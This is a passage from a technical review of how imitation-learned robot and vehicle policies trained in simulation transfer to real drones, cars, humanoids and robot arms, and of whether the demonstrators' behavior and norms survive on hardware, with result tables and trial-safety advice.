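An algorithmic demonstrator does have one advantage for measuring alignment, which is that engineers can compute what it would have done at any moment of a real flight. Schilling, Lecoeur and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation*, trained drones to fly as a group by copying a flocking rule. For two drones a distance r apart, the rule pushes them apart at a speed of a/r and pulls them together at a speed of b × r, where a and b are constants that the engineers choose. These balance at

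r = √(a / b)

The intended spacing is therefore known, and researchers can use motion tracking to check whether the real drones keep to it. Schilling and colleagues trained the policy first in simulation and then on data from real flights, so their experiment doesn't test zero-shot transfer, but the same comparison would work for a policy trained only in simulation. There is no such formula for how much room a human pilot would give a bystander.

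*HyperDrone* includes a small transfer test. Eschmann and Loianno built a simulator that can render millions of camera frames per second, and used it to train a network that compares the current view with a target view and estimates how far the drone has to turn. The training flights came from RAPTOR, the adaptive policy that learned from 1,000 simulated experts. On a real Crazyflie, the network controlled only the direction the drone faced. RAPTOR controlled the rest of the flight, using position data from motion capture.

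The drone turned back and forth between two views as intended. Eschmann and Loianno call this a proof of concept and give no trial count or success rate. The test shows that a vision network trained only on these synthetic images can work with a real camera, but turning to face the right way involves almost no human preferences.

They also argue for training entirely on synthetic data. Nobody can fully interpret a large neural network, so the best way to understand its behavior is to inspect the data that produced it, and researchers can inspect everything a simulator generates. Inspection would help an engineer notice that a flag always stands by the wall, but not that a pilot would have kept farther from a window, because that preference is missing from the data.

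### The results compared

The studies mostly measured whether the drone finished its task or crashed. The only comparisons with human judgment or reference paths took place in simulation.

| Study | Demonstrator | Training signal | Real trials | Success on hardware | Alignment measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | None; one person compared clips | Learned reward | Not reported | All four policies flew the loop | Hand-written reward agreed with the person on 60.7% of non-tied pairs, in simulation |
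| Yang and colleagues | Human pilots and scripts | Cloned actions, then a task score | Examples only | Not reported | Similarity to reference paths, in simulation |
| Sun and colleagues | Mostly trained agents, some human pilots | Cloned actions | 200 or 400 | 60% indoors, 55% outdoors | None; collision rates of 30% and 35% |
| Scaramuzza and Kaufmann | Privileged expert | Copied flight paths | Not in the overview | Flights in several wild settings | None |
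| Messikommer and colleagues | Privileged expert | Copied actions, plus distances from real recordings | 5 | 5 of 5 | None |
| *PILOT* | Privileged expert | Imitation | Demonstrations in three places | Shown as feasible | None |
| Quach and colleagues | Scripted controller | Cloned actions | 40 per setting | 75% indoors, 50% outdoors | Correct turn for each color, as part of success |
| Eschmann and Loianno | RAPTOR, an algorithm | Known turning angles | Not reported | Shown on video | None |

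## Results on road vehicles, mobile robots and legged robots

Cars, wheeled robots and humanoids have more human behavior to learn from than drones do, because people already drive, walk through crowds and record their movements in motion-capture suits. In the studies below, people gave all their demonstrations in the real world, and engineers often imported the recordings into a simulator afterwards. Algorithms produced any demonstrations made inside a simulator. The doubts about whether people drive naturally in simulators therefore don't affect these results, and the results can't resolve those doubts.

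### Following a lane after training on a simulated autopilot

In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) taught a real car to follow a lane using steering examples only from a simulator. The demonstrator was an autopilot that drove at a constant speed and used its exact distance from the center of the lane to steer back toward it. They added drifting random noise to its steering, so the data included recoveries from many positions in the lane.

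Their simulated roads looked like a cartoon. Instead of making them more realistic, the researchers trained a network to translate between simulated and real images. They used about 60,000 simulated frames with steering labels and 58,000 real frames without labels, and no frame in one set had a matching frame in the other. The method has four parts:

1. One encoder compresses simulated images into a short code, and another does the same for real images.
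2. Two decoders turn a code back into an image, one in the simulated style and one in the real style. Encoding a real image and decoding it in the simulated style gives a cartoon version of the same road.
3. Training penalizes translated images that a discriminator can tell from genuine ones. It also penalizes any change in an image after translation to the other style and back.
4. A steering network reads the code and learns to reproduce the autopilot's steering.

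On the real car, the steering command is

c = C( E_real(x) )

where x is the camera image, E_real is the encoder for real images and C is the steering network. C learned from simulated images through the other encoder, so the method works only if both encoders give similar roads similar codes.

The researchers tested the car on a 250-meter private road at 10 km/h, with a safety driver. They also measured each policy's steering error on recorded real images, with steering scaled from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The balanced error weights eight ranges of steering angle equally, so that straight stretches don't dominate.

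| Policy | Steering error | Balanced error | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 m |
| Trained in simulation, no translation | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 m |
| Trained in simulation, real images translated to simulated style | 0.261 | 0.234 | 10 m |
| Trained on simulated images translated to real style | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 m |
| Trained to give simulated and real images similar features | 0.032 | 0.071 | 15 m |
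| Full method | 0.081 | 0.087 | None needed in 3 km |

The policy that always drove straight had the lowest steering error because the road was mostly straight, but the safety driver had to take over every 23 meters. The balanced error was also misleading, since a policy that needed help every 28 meters had the lowest, about half that of the policy that needed none. This is probably because the recorded images mostly show a well-placed car, so they hardly test whether a policy steers back after drifting. The mismatch between steering error and driving performance found with the cloned drivers in Grand Theft Auto also appeared on this real road.

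At that speed, three kilometers takes 18 minutes, and the car covered them in 12 passes over one road with no traffic. Bewley and colleagues also showed the car following lanes on side streets in Cambridge, in sun and rain, again at moments without other traffic. The car generally drove well when the translation was right and needed help when it was wrong, for example when the translator turned a car into a stretch of footpath. The policy's goal was still to follow the lane, so these were failures of competence. Engineers can at least spot such errors by looking at the translated images.

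According to Bewley and colleagues, the system in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, also 2018) has separate modules and bases its driving decisions on a segmentation of the image. The designers chose the categories, so they can see what the segmentation leaves out, which is harder with a learned code.

### Counting tiles in the correct lane

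In *Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-Driving Policy with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Lőrincz, Szemenyei and Moni (2022) ran a smaller test in Duckietown, a model town for toy-sized robots. They chose a path-following program as the demonstrator because it drove much better than a person with a joystick or keyboard would.

A policy trained with DAgger in the standard simulator left the real track after one second. With domain randomization it drove for the full 60 seconds, and so did a version with an image translator like the one in the Cambridge car. The researchers counted the road tiles that each robot crossed in the correct lane, which came to 20 with randomization and 18.5 with translation. (Each figure averages only two runs. The policy that lasted one second somehow has a count of 4.5 tiles, so one of its figures is probably wrong.)

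This count measures rule following on hardware, but it leaves out the tiles a robot crossed in the wrong lane. In simulation, the researchers also measured the time spent outside the permitted area, including in the wrong lane. The median time was zero for both DAgger policies, 0.23 and 0.63 seconds for two cloned policies, and 1.27 seconds for one policy trained by adversarial imitation. The researchers couldn't repeat this measurement on the real track because the robots had no positioning system.

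### Simulators made from recorded driving

Engineers can also build the simulator from recordings of people driving real cars. *Urban Driver* (2021) did this using detailed maps and the positions of detected road users, then ran the policy trained in that simulator on real self-driving vehicles.

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, worked with camera images instead. They built two simulators. One estimates the distance to each point in a recorded image and redraws the scene from a slightly different position, typically less than 4 meters away. The other is a *world model*, a network that generates the next camera frame from earlier frames and the car's new position. The largest training set contained 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours.

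The recordings don't show what the driver would have done from positions the car never reached, so a second kind of model plans a path from the simulated car's current position to where the recorded car was a few seconds later. The policy drives in the simulator and learns to copy these plans. The procedure resembles DAgger, except that a model of human drivers supplies the labels instead of a person, so the labels for unusual positions are predictions about human driving.

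| | Copying recordings only | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Settled into a normal lane position, in simulation | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change, in simulation | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Share of distance in use, real cars | Not reported | 48% | 52% |

Again, the policy with the lowest prediction error drove worst. However, training in the simulators taught the policy to steer using visual defects that grew in the redrawn images as the simulated car moved away from the recorded path. This is a form of causal confusion, since real camera images don't contain these defects. Goff and colleagues reduced the problem by adding noise that limited the visual information reaching the steering network to about 700 bits.

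The world model has a different weakness. It also receives frames from later in the recording, so it generates events that lead to the recorded ending. In one example, it turned a traffic light green. This matters little for a policy that only steers, but one that also controlled speed could learn to expect lights to change in its favor.

About 500 openpilot users drove with the two policies for roughly two months, making about 87,000 trips. The policies steered, while a conventional cruise control managed the speed. Drivers could switch the system off at any time, so the share of distance driven with it on is evidence that they accepted the steering. That evidence is weak, because they may have switched it off for reasons unrelated to the policy or put up with a lane position they disliked. The study doesn't report crashes or how often drivers had to correct a dangerous mistake.

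A closer test of alignment would compare the driving just before and after each switch between human and policy control. The driver steers for part of a trip and the policy steers for the rest, often on the same road. If a driver usually keeps 40 cm farther from parked trucks than the policy does, the difference should appear in the logs.

### Mobile robots among people

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Compliant Navigation through Raw Depth Inputs with Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a small wheeled robot to move among pedestrians. Their "expert" was the *social force model*, a formula for how pedestrians move. In the simplified version they used, a pedestrian's acceleration is

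dv/dt = F_desired + F_social

where F_desired pulls the pedestrian toward a destination and F_social represents the effect of people nearby. The researchers put a simulated depth camera on one of the pedestrians and recorded 10,000 pairs of observations and actions in six kinds of encounter, such as overtaking someone or crossing paths with a group.

They first cloned this behavior, then improved the policy by adversarial imitation. A discriminator D gives each pair of state s and action a a score, and training adjusts it to increase

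E_policy[ D(s, a) ] − E_expert[ D(s, a) ]

where E is an average over the policy's or the expert's behavior. The policy treats D as a cost and tries to lower it, so it earns most by behaving in ways that D scores like the expert's. The researchers also added a penalty for collisions, in case the social force model wasn't careful enough.

In simulation, the adversarial policy kept a larger minimum distance from pedestrians than the cloned policy in all six kinds of encounter, and it finished sooner in most. Tai and colleagues count the larger distance as an improvement. It suggests greater safety, but a faithful imitator would keep the same distance as the expert. If the expert passes people at 0.8 meters, a policy that passes at 1.2 meters differs from the expert as much as one that passes at 0.4. The study compares the two policies' distances with each other, not with the expert's, so it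 doesn't show which policy imitated the expert better.

The researchers then ran the adversarial policy on a real TurtleBot in an office. They report that the robot navigated in a socially compliant way but give no distances, collision counts or success rate.

Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, used real data instead. Over two weeks, they collected more than 11 hours of driving on a busy university campus, often with 5 to 30 people around the robot. An automatic controller followed a set path, and a human operator took over when necessary. The robot was following its controller in 73% of the data, so most of the recorded driving came from an algorithm rather than a person.

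The researchers kept the data the same and changed how the policy learned from it. They added mirror images of every scene, had the policy predict three actions at a time, and periodically moved the network's weights partway toward random values, among other changes. They tested each policy in 24 real runs among four to six people:

| Policy | Success rate | Collisions per meter | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
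| Plain behavior cloning | 38% | 0.06 | 23.3 s |
| Improved training | 79% | 0.01 | 28.2 s |
| Earlier cloning method (SCAND) | 25% | 0.08 | 37.5 s |

The improved policy collided about once every 100 meters, compared with once every 17 meters for the plain cloning policy. Its collisions were also milder, often light clips during turns instead of head-on impacts. The plain cloning policy was faster largely because it often drove straight into people.

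The simulator overestimated the improved policy's success rate, which was 98% in simulated runs and 79% in real ones. The policy therefore failed about ten times as often on hardware. The simulated and real runs were not matched, and the simulated pedestrians followed a standard collision-avoidance rule, which may have made them easier to get around than real people.

### Did either robot keep the social norms?

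Han's group has the better evidence of safe behavior around people, since its policy learned from encounters with real pedestrians and the tests counted real collisions. But neither study measured any social norm on real robots except not hitting people. Han and colleagues left out distance to people because a small distance can be acceptable, for instance when someone chooses to walk beside the robot.

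That is a good argument against a single minimum distance, but the operator's own behavior could serve as the standard. The operator who collected the data also drove the test course, and the robot already tracks the people around it, so the researchers could compare how closely the operator and the policy pass someone standing still. If the operator usually leaves a meter and the policy leaves 60 cm, the policy is less courteous than the operator, even if it never touches anyone.

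Mirroring the demonstrations can also erase a norm. If the operator always passes oncoming people on the right, mirroring adds an equal number of passes on the left, so the policy cannot learn the convention from the data. Since mirroring greatly improved the success rate in simulation, it may be better to keep it for people standing still and drop it for oncoming pedestrians.

The operator could also guess from someone's posture that they were about to step aside, while the robot received only people's positions. Han and colleagues suggest giving demonstrators virtual-reality goggles that show only what the robot can sense.

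### How an adversarial motion prior works

For legged robots, the human behavior to preserve is usually a way of moving. An *adversarial motion prior* rewards a policy for moving like a set of recorded motions, without making it follow any one recording step by step. Peng and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 for simulated characters, and robot researchers now use it as follows:

1. Record a person with motion capture and convert the movements to the robot's joints and proportions.
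2. Let a policy practice in simulation, where it earns a task reward for things like walking at the commanded speed.
3. Train a discriminator to tell short pieces of the recorded motion from short pieces of the policy's motion.
4. Add a style reward that is higher when the discriminator takes the policy's motion for recorded motion.
5. Copy only the policy to the robot.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, use this form:

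r_style = −log( 1 − D(s_t, s_{t+1}) )

r_total = r_task + λ · r_style

Here s_t and s_{t+1} are the robot's states at two successive steps, and D is a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the movement looks more like the recordings. The weight λ is 0.5. The style reward is about 0.1 when D = 0.1, 0.7 when D = 0.5 and 2.3 when D = 0.9.

This reward has no upper limit as D approaches 1. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, use a common alternative that does:

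r_style = max[ 0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)² ]

They train D toward 1 for reference motion and −1 for the policy's motion, so the reward runs from 0 to 1 as D rises from −1 to 1. (They also multiply it by a constant.)

The discriminator never runs on the robot, so its scores can't drift, but the policy also gets no reward there for keeping the demonstrated style. Because the discriminator scores only short pieces of motion, it can preserve how a person swings their arms but not why they crossed the room. The robot's purpose comes from the task reward and the operator's commands.

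### Humanoid results from 2026

Lu and colleagues trained one policy from three recorded clips of a person walking, running, and falling and getting up. During training, one discriminator handled walking and running, and a second took over when the robot's body tilted too far. A real Unitree G1 running the policy got up from its front and from its back, then walked and ran. The researchers describe its gait as consistent with the clips, including heel-to-toe contact, but they don't measure the similarity.

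Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, compared the hip and knee angles of a real Booster T1 with those of a simulated one over a full stride, at a walk of 0.6 meters per second and a run of 2 meters per second. The real and simulated cycles had similar shapes, so the robot's gait transferred well. They did not compare either cycle with the human recordings. The training data already differed somewhat from those recordings, because the researchers had removed clips that the robot couldn't perform well and added motion generated by simulated robots.

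A style reward can also make a robot more competent. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a real Noetix N2 on stairs, slopes and rough ground, with 20 trials at each level of difficulty. The robot crossed difficult ground more reliably with the style reward than without it, when it swayed, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles on very complex terrain. Human-like movement may therefore raise the success rate, but the success rate doesn't show how human-like the movement is.

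A policy can become more robust without learning a human style of movement. Lee and colleagues trained their discriminator on forces, momentum and foot contacts from computed motions, with no human recordings. In simulated push tests, their policy stayed upright 91% of the time, compared with 73% for an ordinary motion prior built from the same computed motions. They showed the real robot recovering from pushes but did not count how often it did so. They note that their method does nothing specific to make joint movements look natural.

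Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured likeness to a person most directly in *HuMBLE*, though without an adversarial prior. They argue that such priors are sensitive to training settings and give engineers only indirect control over the resulting movement. Their policy learned from about three hours of motion capture in two stages. It first copied an expert that had access to the full recorded motion. It then trained in parallel on following recorded motions and following arbitrary speed commands.

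On a simulated G1, the final policy's joint angles differed from the converted human motion by an average of 0.055 radians (about 3 degrees) after correction for small timing differences. The expert's error was about 2 degrees. When the researchers removed the recorded motions from the second stage, the robot soon developed a wobbling torso and unnatural arm swings. With only the recorded motions, it fell when told to step sideways. A policy can therefore lose the demonstrator's style during training, before it reaches a real robot.

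Zhang and colleagues measured how well the real robots followed speed commands. For most commands on Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1, the errors in simulation and reality differed by no more than 0.05 meters per second and 0.10 radians per second. They judged the real gait by eye, pointing to arm swing, straightened knees and heel-to-toe rolling that the robot's standard controller lacked. The gait probably kept much of its human character, but they did not measure this.

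*HybridMimic* (2026) comes closer to measuring alignment after transfer. Motion-capture cameras tracked a real humanoid as it copied four recorded motions, including a sidestep and a kick. The robot's base position error was about 13% lower than with BeyondMimic, an earlier method. This error shows how far the robot was from the right place, but it doesn't show whether its arms and legs moved like the person's. The figure also leaves out failures, because the researchers collected three successful trials per motion.

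Measuring the whole pose on hardware should be fairly easy. *PressMimic* (2026) defines a measure of the average difference between the robot's joint angles and the human demonstrator's, and a real humanoid already records its own joint angles. Chen's group had such recordings for the hip and knee. If the 3-degree error in *HuMBLE* rose to 4 degrees on a real G1, the robot would have kept most of the person's style. If it rose to 15 degrees, the robot would have kept its balance but lost much of the person's gait.

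### What survived on hardware

| Behavior | Evidence on hardware | Compared with the demonstrator on hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Motion style | Joint cycles similar to simulation (Chen and colleagues); human-like gait judged by eye (Zhang and colleagues) | Base position only (*HybridMimic*) |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0.01 collisions per meter, after training on real data (Han and colleagues) | Not for passing distance |
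| Social distance | No figures from either mobile robot study | No |
| Rule following | 3 km of lane following (Bewley and colleagues); 20 tiles in the correct lane (Lőrincz and colleagues) | Not needed for a written rule |

The best evidence of transfer from simulation is for motion style, because several humanoids kept recognizable features of human walking without further training. The collision result is numerically stronger, but that policy learned from real data, so it provides little evidence about transfer. Lane keeping also transferred, although the rule was simple and the roads had no moving traffic. Neither driving study tested giving way or stopping at a light.

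The evidence is weakest for social distance, which is also the behavior for which engineers most need demonstrations. They can write down a lane boundary and check it with a camera, but the right distance from a person depends on the situation. A test would therefore have to compare the robot with a human operator in each type of encounter.

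## Results on robot arms and the effect of adding real data

Robot arms provide the most direct evidence on whether behavior that people demonstrate inside a simulator survives on a real robot. Most of the drone studies used algorithms as demonstrators, and the people in the car and humanoid studies gave their demonstrations in the real world. With arms, several groups have had people operate a simulated robot and then run the resulting policy on a physical one. (The drawer trials in *CRITICHACK* and the box-opening trials with FLORA also used real arms, but they tested learned rewards.)

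### Early results from simulated demonstrations

Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained policies with a mix of an imitation reward and a task reward. People gave 30 demonstrations of each task in a physics simulator, which took less than half an hour per task. The policies then ran on a real Kinova Jaco arm without further training. The arm lifted a block in 16 of 25 trials (64%) and stacked one block on another in 7 of 20 (35%).

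In the stacking trials, the arm reached the block every time and lifted it 80% of the time, so the failures look like a lack of competence. One likely cause is that the real blocks were foam, which deformed and bounced, while the simulated ones were rigid.

In another task, which the researchers tested only in simulation, the policy had to clear two blocks off a table. It eventually found a strategy that the human operators had not used. The imitation reward favored the human strategy, but the task reward outweighed it.

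Wang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CyberDemo*, used a harder robot to control, an arm with a 16-joint hand. A camera tracked the demonstrator's own hand, and the simulated robot copied its movements. The researchers recorded about 30 minutes of demonstrations in simulation, then used the simulator to create many variations:

- They rendered the same runs with new camera positions, lighting and textures.
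- They swapped in different objects and added noise to the recorded actions until a version succeeded.
- They moved the objects and adjusted the arm's path to match, making the largest changes where precision mattered least.

Finally, they fine-tuned the policy on three minutes of real demonstrations per task. The table compares it with the best of three baselines, which used image networks pretrained on other pictures or videos and then fine-tuned on real demonstrations. Each figure is the number of successes in 20 real trials:

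| Task | *CyberDemo*, familiar conditions | Best baseline, familiar conditions | *CyberDemo*, new positions and lighting | Best baseline, new positions and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle on a plate | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Put a can on a plate | 14 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Pour boxes from a bottle | 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Turn a valve | 15 | 11 | 13 | 6 |

The simulated demonstrations helped most when conditions changed, but they weren't enough by themselves. In a separate comparison, a policy trained on 50 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 74% of the easiest simulated tests and in none of the real ones. A policy trained on 15 simulated and 35 real demonstrations succeeded in 50% of real trials under familiar conditions, compared with 10% for a policy trained on only 50 real demonstrations. Wang and colleagues found that the real-only policy relied on the arm's joint positions instead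 of the camera images, a form of causal confusion.

### Zero-shot results in 2026

These early success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Jawale, Pleines and colleagues (2026), in *ScheduleGen*, reported better zero-shot results on a two-armed robot. Their method turns about five demonstrations into a large simulated dataset:

1. Divide each demonstration into skills, such as grasping a cup, and store each skill's movements relative to the object involved.
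2. Put the objects in new positions and shift the skills to match.
3. Plan motions that connect the skills without collisions.
4. Schedule the two arms to finish as early as possible without hitting each other.
5. Run the result in the simulator and keep it if the task succeeds.

A policy trained on 1,000 of these runs stacked bowls in their normal layout in 75% of 20 real episodes. It used no real demonstrations at all. A cube-stacking policy, whose simulated data grew out of five real demonstrations, succeeded in 65% of 20. The difference is only two episodes, so it could easily be chance. In a trash-disposal task, success fell from 75% to 50% when the cup and the bin both switched sides. (The study's data-generation rates count how often the method produced a usable simulated run, so they aren't comparable with these results.)

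Careful calibration probably helped. The researchers matched the simulated robot, cameras, workspace and object shapes to the real ones, then randomized the lighting, appearance and camera settings.

However, the policies learn only part of what the demonstrator did. The method keeps the way an operator grasps and releases objects, but it replaces the timing and the route between those actions. If an operator carries a full mug slowly around a laptop, the planner could send the arm straight over the laptop because that route is shorter and collision-free. The method preserves the order of the steps only if someone records it as a constraint, for example that one arm must finish pouring before the other picks up the bowl.

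*CyberDemo* has a similar weakness. It merges very small movements into single actions to remove tremors and accidental halts, but this could also remove a deliberate pause. These losses happen before training, so a perfect simulator would not prevent them.

### Learning from corrections on hardware

When a policy doesn't transfer well, a person can correct it on the real robot. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, tested this on a Franka arm that assembled a small table. Their simulated demonstrators were privileged experts, trained by trial and error on hand-written rewards. The policy cloned 10,000 successful expert runs per task, and people became involved only afterwards:

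1. The policy runs on the real arm while a person watches.
2. If the arm makes a mistake or gets stuck, the person takes over with a 3D mouse.
3. The computer records the arm's joint positions before and after the correction.
4. A second network, the *residual policy*, learns to predict the difference. A *gate* learns to predict when the person would step in.

The original policy stays unchanged. The final action is

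a = a_base + g · a_residual

where g is 1 when the gate calls for a correction and 0 otherwise. If the original policy would move a joint to 40 degrees and the residual is −3, the joint moves to 37 degrees with the gate on and 40 with it off. (For the gripper, a correction switches between open and closed.)

The results come from 20 real trials per task:

| Task | Real runs used for training | Corrections | Success |
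|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop into a corner | 20 | 62 | 100% |
| Grasp and lift a table leg | 100 | 434 | 95% |
| Insert the leg into its hole | 90 | 489 | 45% |
| Screw the leg in | 17 | 58 | 85% |

The average was 81%, and it was 82% when a person, rather than the gate, decided when to apply the residual. The researchers also created five large mismatches between simulation and reality, such as faulty perception and a weak controller. Their method still averaged 77%, compared with 18% for the best alternative.

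### Training on simulated and real data together

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, combined human demonstrations with practice in a simulator. They started from OpenVLA and π0.5, existing models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. People gave 20 to 50 demonstrations per task on a real Franka arm. The researchers replayed these in a simulator and generated 1,000 variations, leaving out long stretches of the arm moving through empty space.

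Training had two stages. The policy first cloned a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. It then practiced in the simulator on a reward written by engineers, while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations. The second stage minimizes

L = L_RL + β · L_real

where L_RL falls as the policy earns more reward, L_real measures how far its actions are from those in the real demonstrations, and β sets the weight of the demonstrations.

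The first two columns below give average success over four tasks: picking and placing an object, pushing a cube, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer. The other columns give π0.5's results on picking and placing under familiar conditions, with new kinds of object, and with the arm starting from an unfamiliar pose (5 cm away and turned by 30 degrees). All the results are from the real arm.

| Training | OpenVLA, four tasks | π0.5, four tasks | Familiar conditions | New objects | New starting poses |
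|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9% | 27% | 72% | 25% | 40% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40% | 46% | 69% | 31% | 55% |
| Both, then practice in simulation | 64% | 66% | 81% | 56% | 70% |

Practice in simulation helped most where the real demonstrations offered little guidance. With new objects, success was 25 percentage points higher than from cloning the same simulated and real data, compared with 12 points under familiar conditions. The gain doesn't seem to come just from having better simulated data. On the drawer-opening task, π0.5 reached 20% when it cloned a similar amount of data from a policy that had already practiced, but 65% when it practiced itself. (The researchers tested one trained policy per condition, and each drawer result comes from only 20 trials.)

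In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined simulation data with recordings of people doing the tasks with their own hands. Their policy learned robot movements mainly from simulation and real-world appearance mainly from the human recordings. After fine-tuning on 80 real robot runs per task, it succeeded in 62.5% of trials in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 8.8% for a policy trained only on the robot runs. Because the researchers discarded the parts of the network that handled human hand movements before fine-tuning, the human recordings may have taught the robot more about how real scenes look than about how people prefer to move.

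### Whether corrections restore the demonstrator's intention

All of these methods raised task success, but none of the studies measured whether the robot's behavior also matched what people wanted in other ways. Jiang's group describes its corrected robot recovering from errors and acting with regard for safety, but bases this only on qualitative observation. Shi's group judged trials by whether the robot completed the task, not by how well it moved.

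Corrections could restore an intention, because a person can correct anything they dislike, but whether they do depends largely on their instructions. Suppose the arm reliably delivers a mug but carries it over a laptop. An operator who steps in only when the arm gets stuck won't correct this. The gate also learns from moments without a correction, so it will learn not to correct the arm above the laptop. An operator who also steps in when the arm succeeds in an unwanted way could teach it to go around.

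Even the success rate can hide an objective failure. In the cube-pushing task, three cubes of different colors stood on the table and the instruction named one. Shi and colleagues grouped pushing the wrong cube and failing to push the right one together as failures. After all its training, π0.5 succeeded in only 18% of trials, while a robot that always pushed a cube chosen at random would succeed in about 33%. π0.5 must therefore have often failed to push any cube properly or chosen the wrong cube more often than chance. These two problems need different fixes, and sorting the failures by type would show which explanation is right.

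### Whether fine-tuning can erase demonstrated behavior

Further training can erase skills the policy already had. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two that kept training the original policy and gave extra weight to the corrections. Both tended to overwrite the original policy, and one often got worse with more corrections. Jiang and colleagues' method avoided this problem by keeping the corrections in a separate network.

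Practice in simulation can have the same effect. When Shi's group removed the real demonstrations from the second stage, π0.5's success rate at picking and placing on real robots fell from 81% to 40%, even though its success rate in simulation kept rising.

Broader experience before fine-tuning may help a policy retain its performance. In *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation with a reward for resembling the expert demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on a few real ones. They report that it lost less performance during fine-tuning than policies trained only on recorded data, because it had visited a wider range of states.

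These studies detected the losses because success fell. A demonstrator's habits could disappear while success rises, as may have happened when the *UAV-Flow++* drone practiced in simulation. Continuing to imitate real demonstrations should help preserve such habits, at least in the situations that people demonstrated. But engineers who choose β only for its effect on success could pick a value that allows the habits to be lost.

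A direct test would be to set aside some demonstrated situations and run the policy in them before and after each round of training. If success rose from 70% to 85% but the arm's average distance from a person's hand fell from 20 cm to 8 cm, the extra training would have made the robot more competent but less careful than the demonstrator.

### The first hardware trials

Engineers should begin with conditions in which a mistake does little harm. The first three precautions below apply together from the first run:

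1. **Low speed.** Suppose it takes half a second for a person to notice a mistake and stop the arm. At 0.1 meters per second the arm travels 5 cm in that time, but at 1 meter per second it travels 50 cm. The limit belongs in the arm's controller, so that the policy can't override it.
2. **A limited workspace.** The controller should also keep the arm inside a small area, with soft or cheap objects. If the task is to pick up one mug, the area should include a second mug, or the robot will have no chance to choose the wrong one.
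3. **A person able to stop the robot.** This person should have no other job during the run and should test the stop button before each session.
4. **Wider conditions.** Once the results are good enough, the engineers can raise the speed, enlarge the area, or add new objects and lighting, one change at a time. If several things change at once, they won't know which one caused a new failure.

Low speed can itself cause failures, because some tasks depend on momentum and the policy may never have been trained to move slowly. Engineers should expect these failures but still run the slow stage. A policy retrained on corrections is a new policy, so it should go back to the first stage.

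The person who intervenes should record the reason immediately, while it is still clear what they saw:

| What the person saw | Label | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reached for the right mug and missed | Competence failure | Add the correction to the training data |
| The arm firmly grasped the wrong mug | Objective failure | Look for the cause in the demonstrations or reward before training further |
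| The arm took the right mug but passed too close to someone's hand | Objective failure, broken limit | Keep people out of reach until the engineers have fixed it |
| The arm moved unexpectedly and the person stopped it as a precaution | Unclear | Reconstruct the run before choosing a label |

When a person intervenes in a run, no one sees how it would have ended. Engineers can sometimes find out by recreating the moments before the intervention in the simulator and letting the policy continue. If the simulated arm picks up the wrong mug, the person probably prevented an objective failure. If it finishes the task safely, the run should still count as an intervention, because the simulator may be missing whatever made the real arm move unexpectedly.

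## Estimating real failure rates from simulated and real trials

After the first cautious trials, engineers need to know how often a robot will fail in ordinary use. A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight, while a person has to set up, watch and reset every real one. Simulated tests can replace some of the real ones if their outcomes match closely enough. The most direct way to check this is a *paired trial*, in which engineers run the same test case once in simulation and once on hardware.

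### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and real trials of a full-size car. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, rather than a policy trained to copy a person. The car had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped out, hesitated in the road and walked on.

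The researchers built a detailed simulation of a real test site and varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run was safe if the center of the car always stayed more than 2.5 meters from the center of the pedestrian. (The front bumper is 2.1 meters from the car's center.) About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases broke this condition. The researchers then picked seven cases and ran them 23 times on the real track with a dummy:

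| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs that broke the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous situations. This saved a lot of work, because testing on the track took eight people half a day to set up and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

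Simulation was much worse at predicting distances. In one case that passed in simulation, the simulated car stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 meters on the first track run, then 6.36 and 5.73 meters on the next two. In another case, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 meters over five runs.

Some of this variation came from the test itself, since a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore re-simulated four of the runs with the timing they had recorded on the track. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by about a meter on average, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4 meters. Someone who judged the uncertainty by repeating the simulation would have greatly underestimated it.

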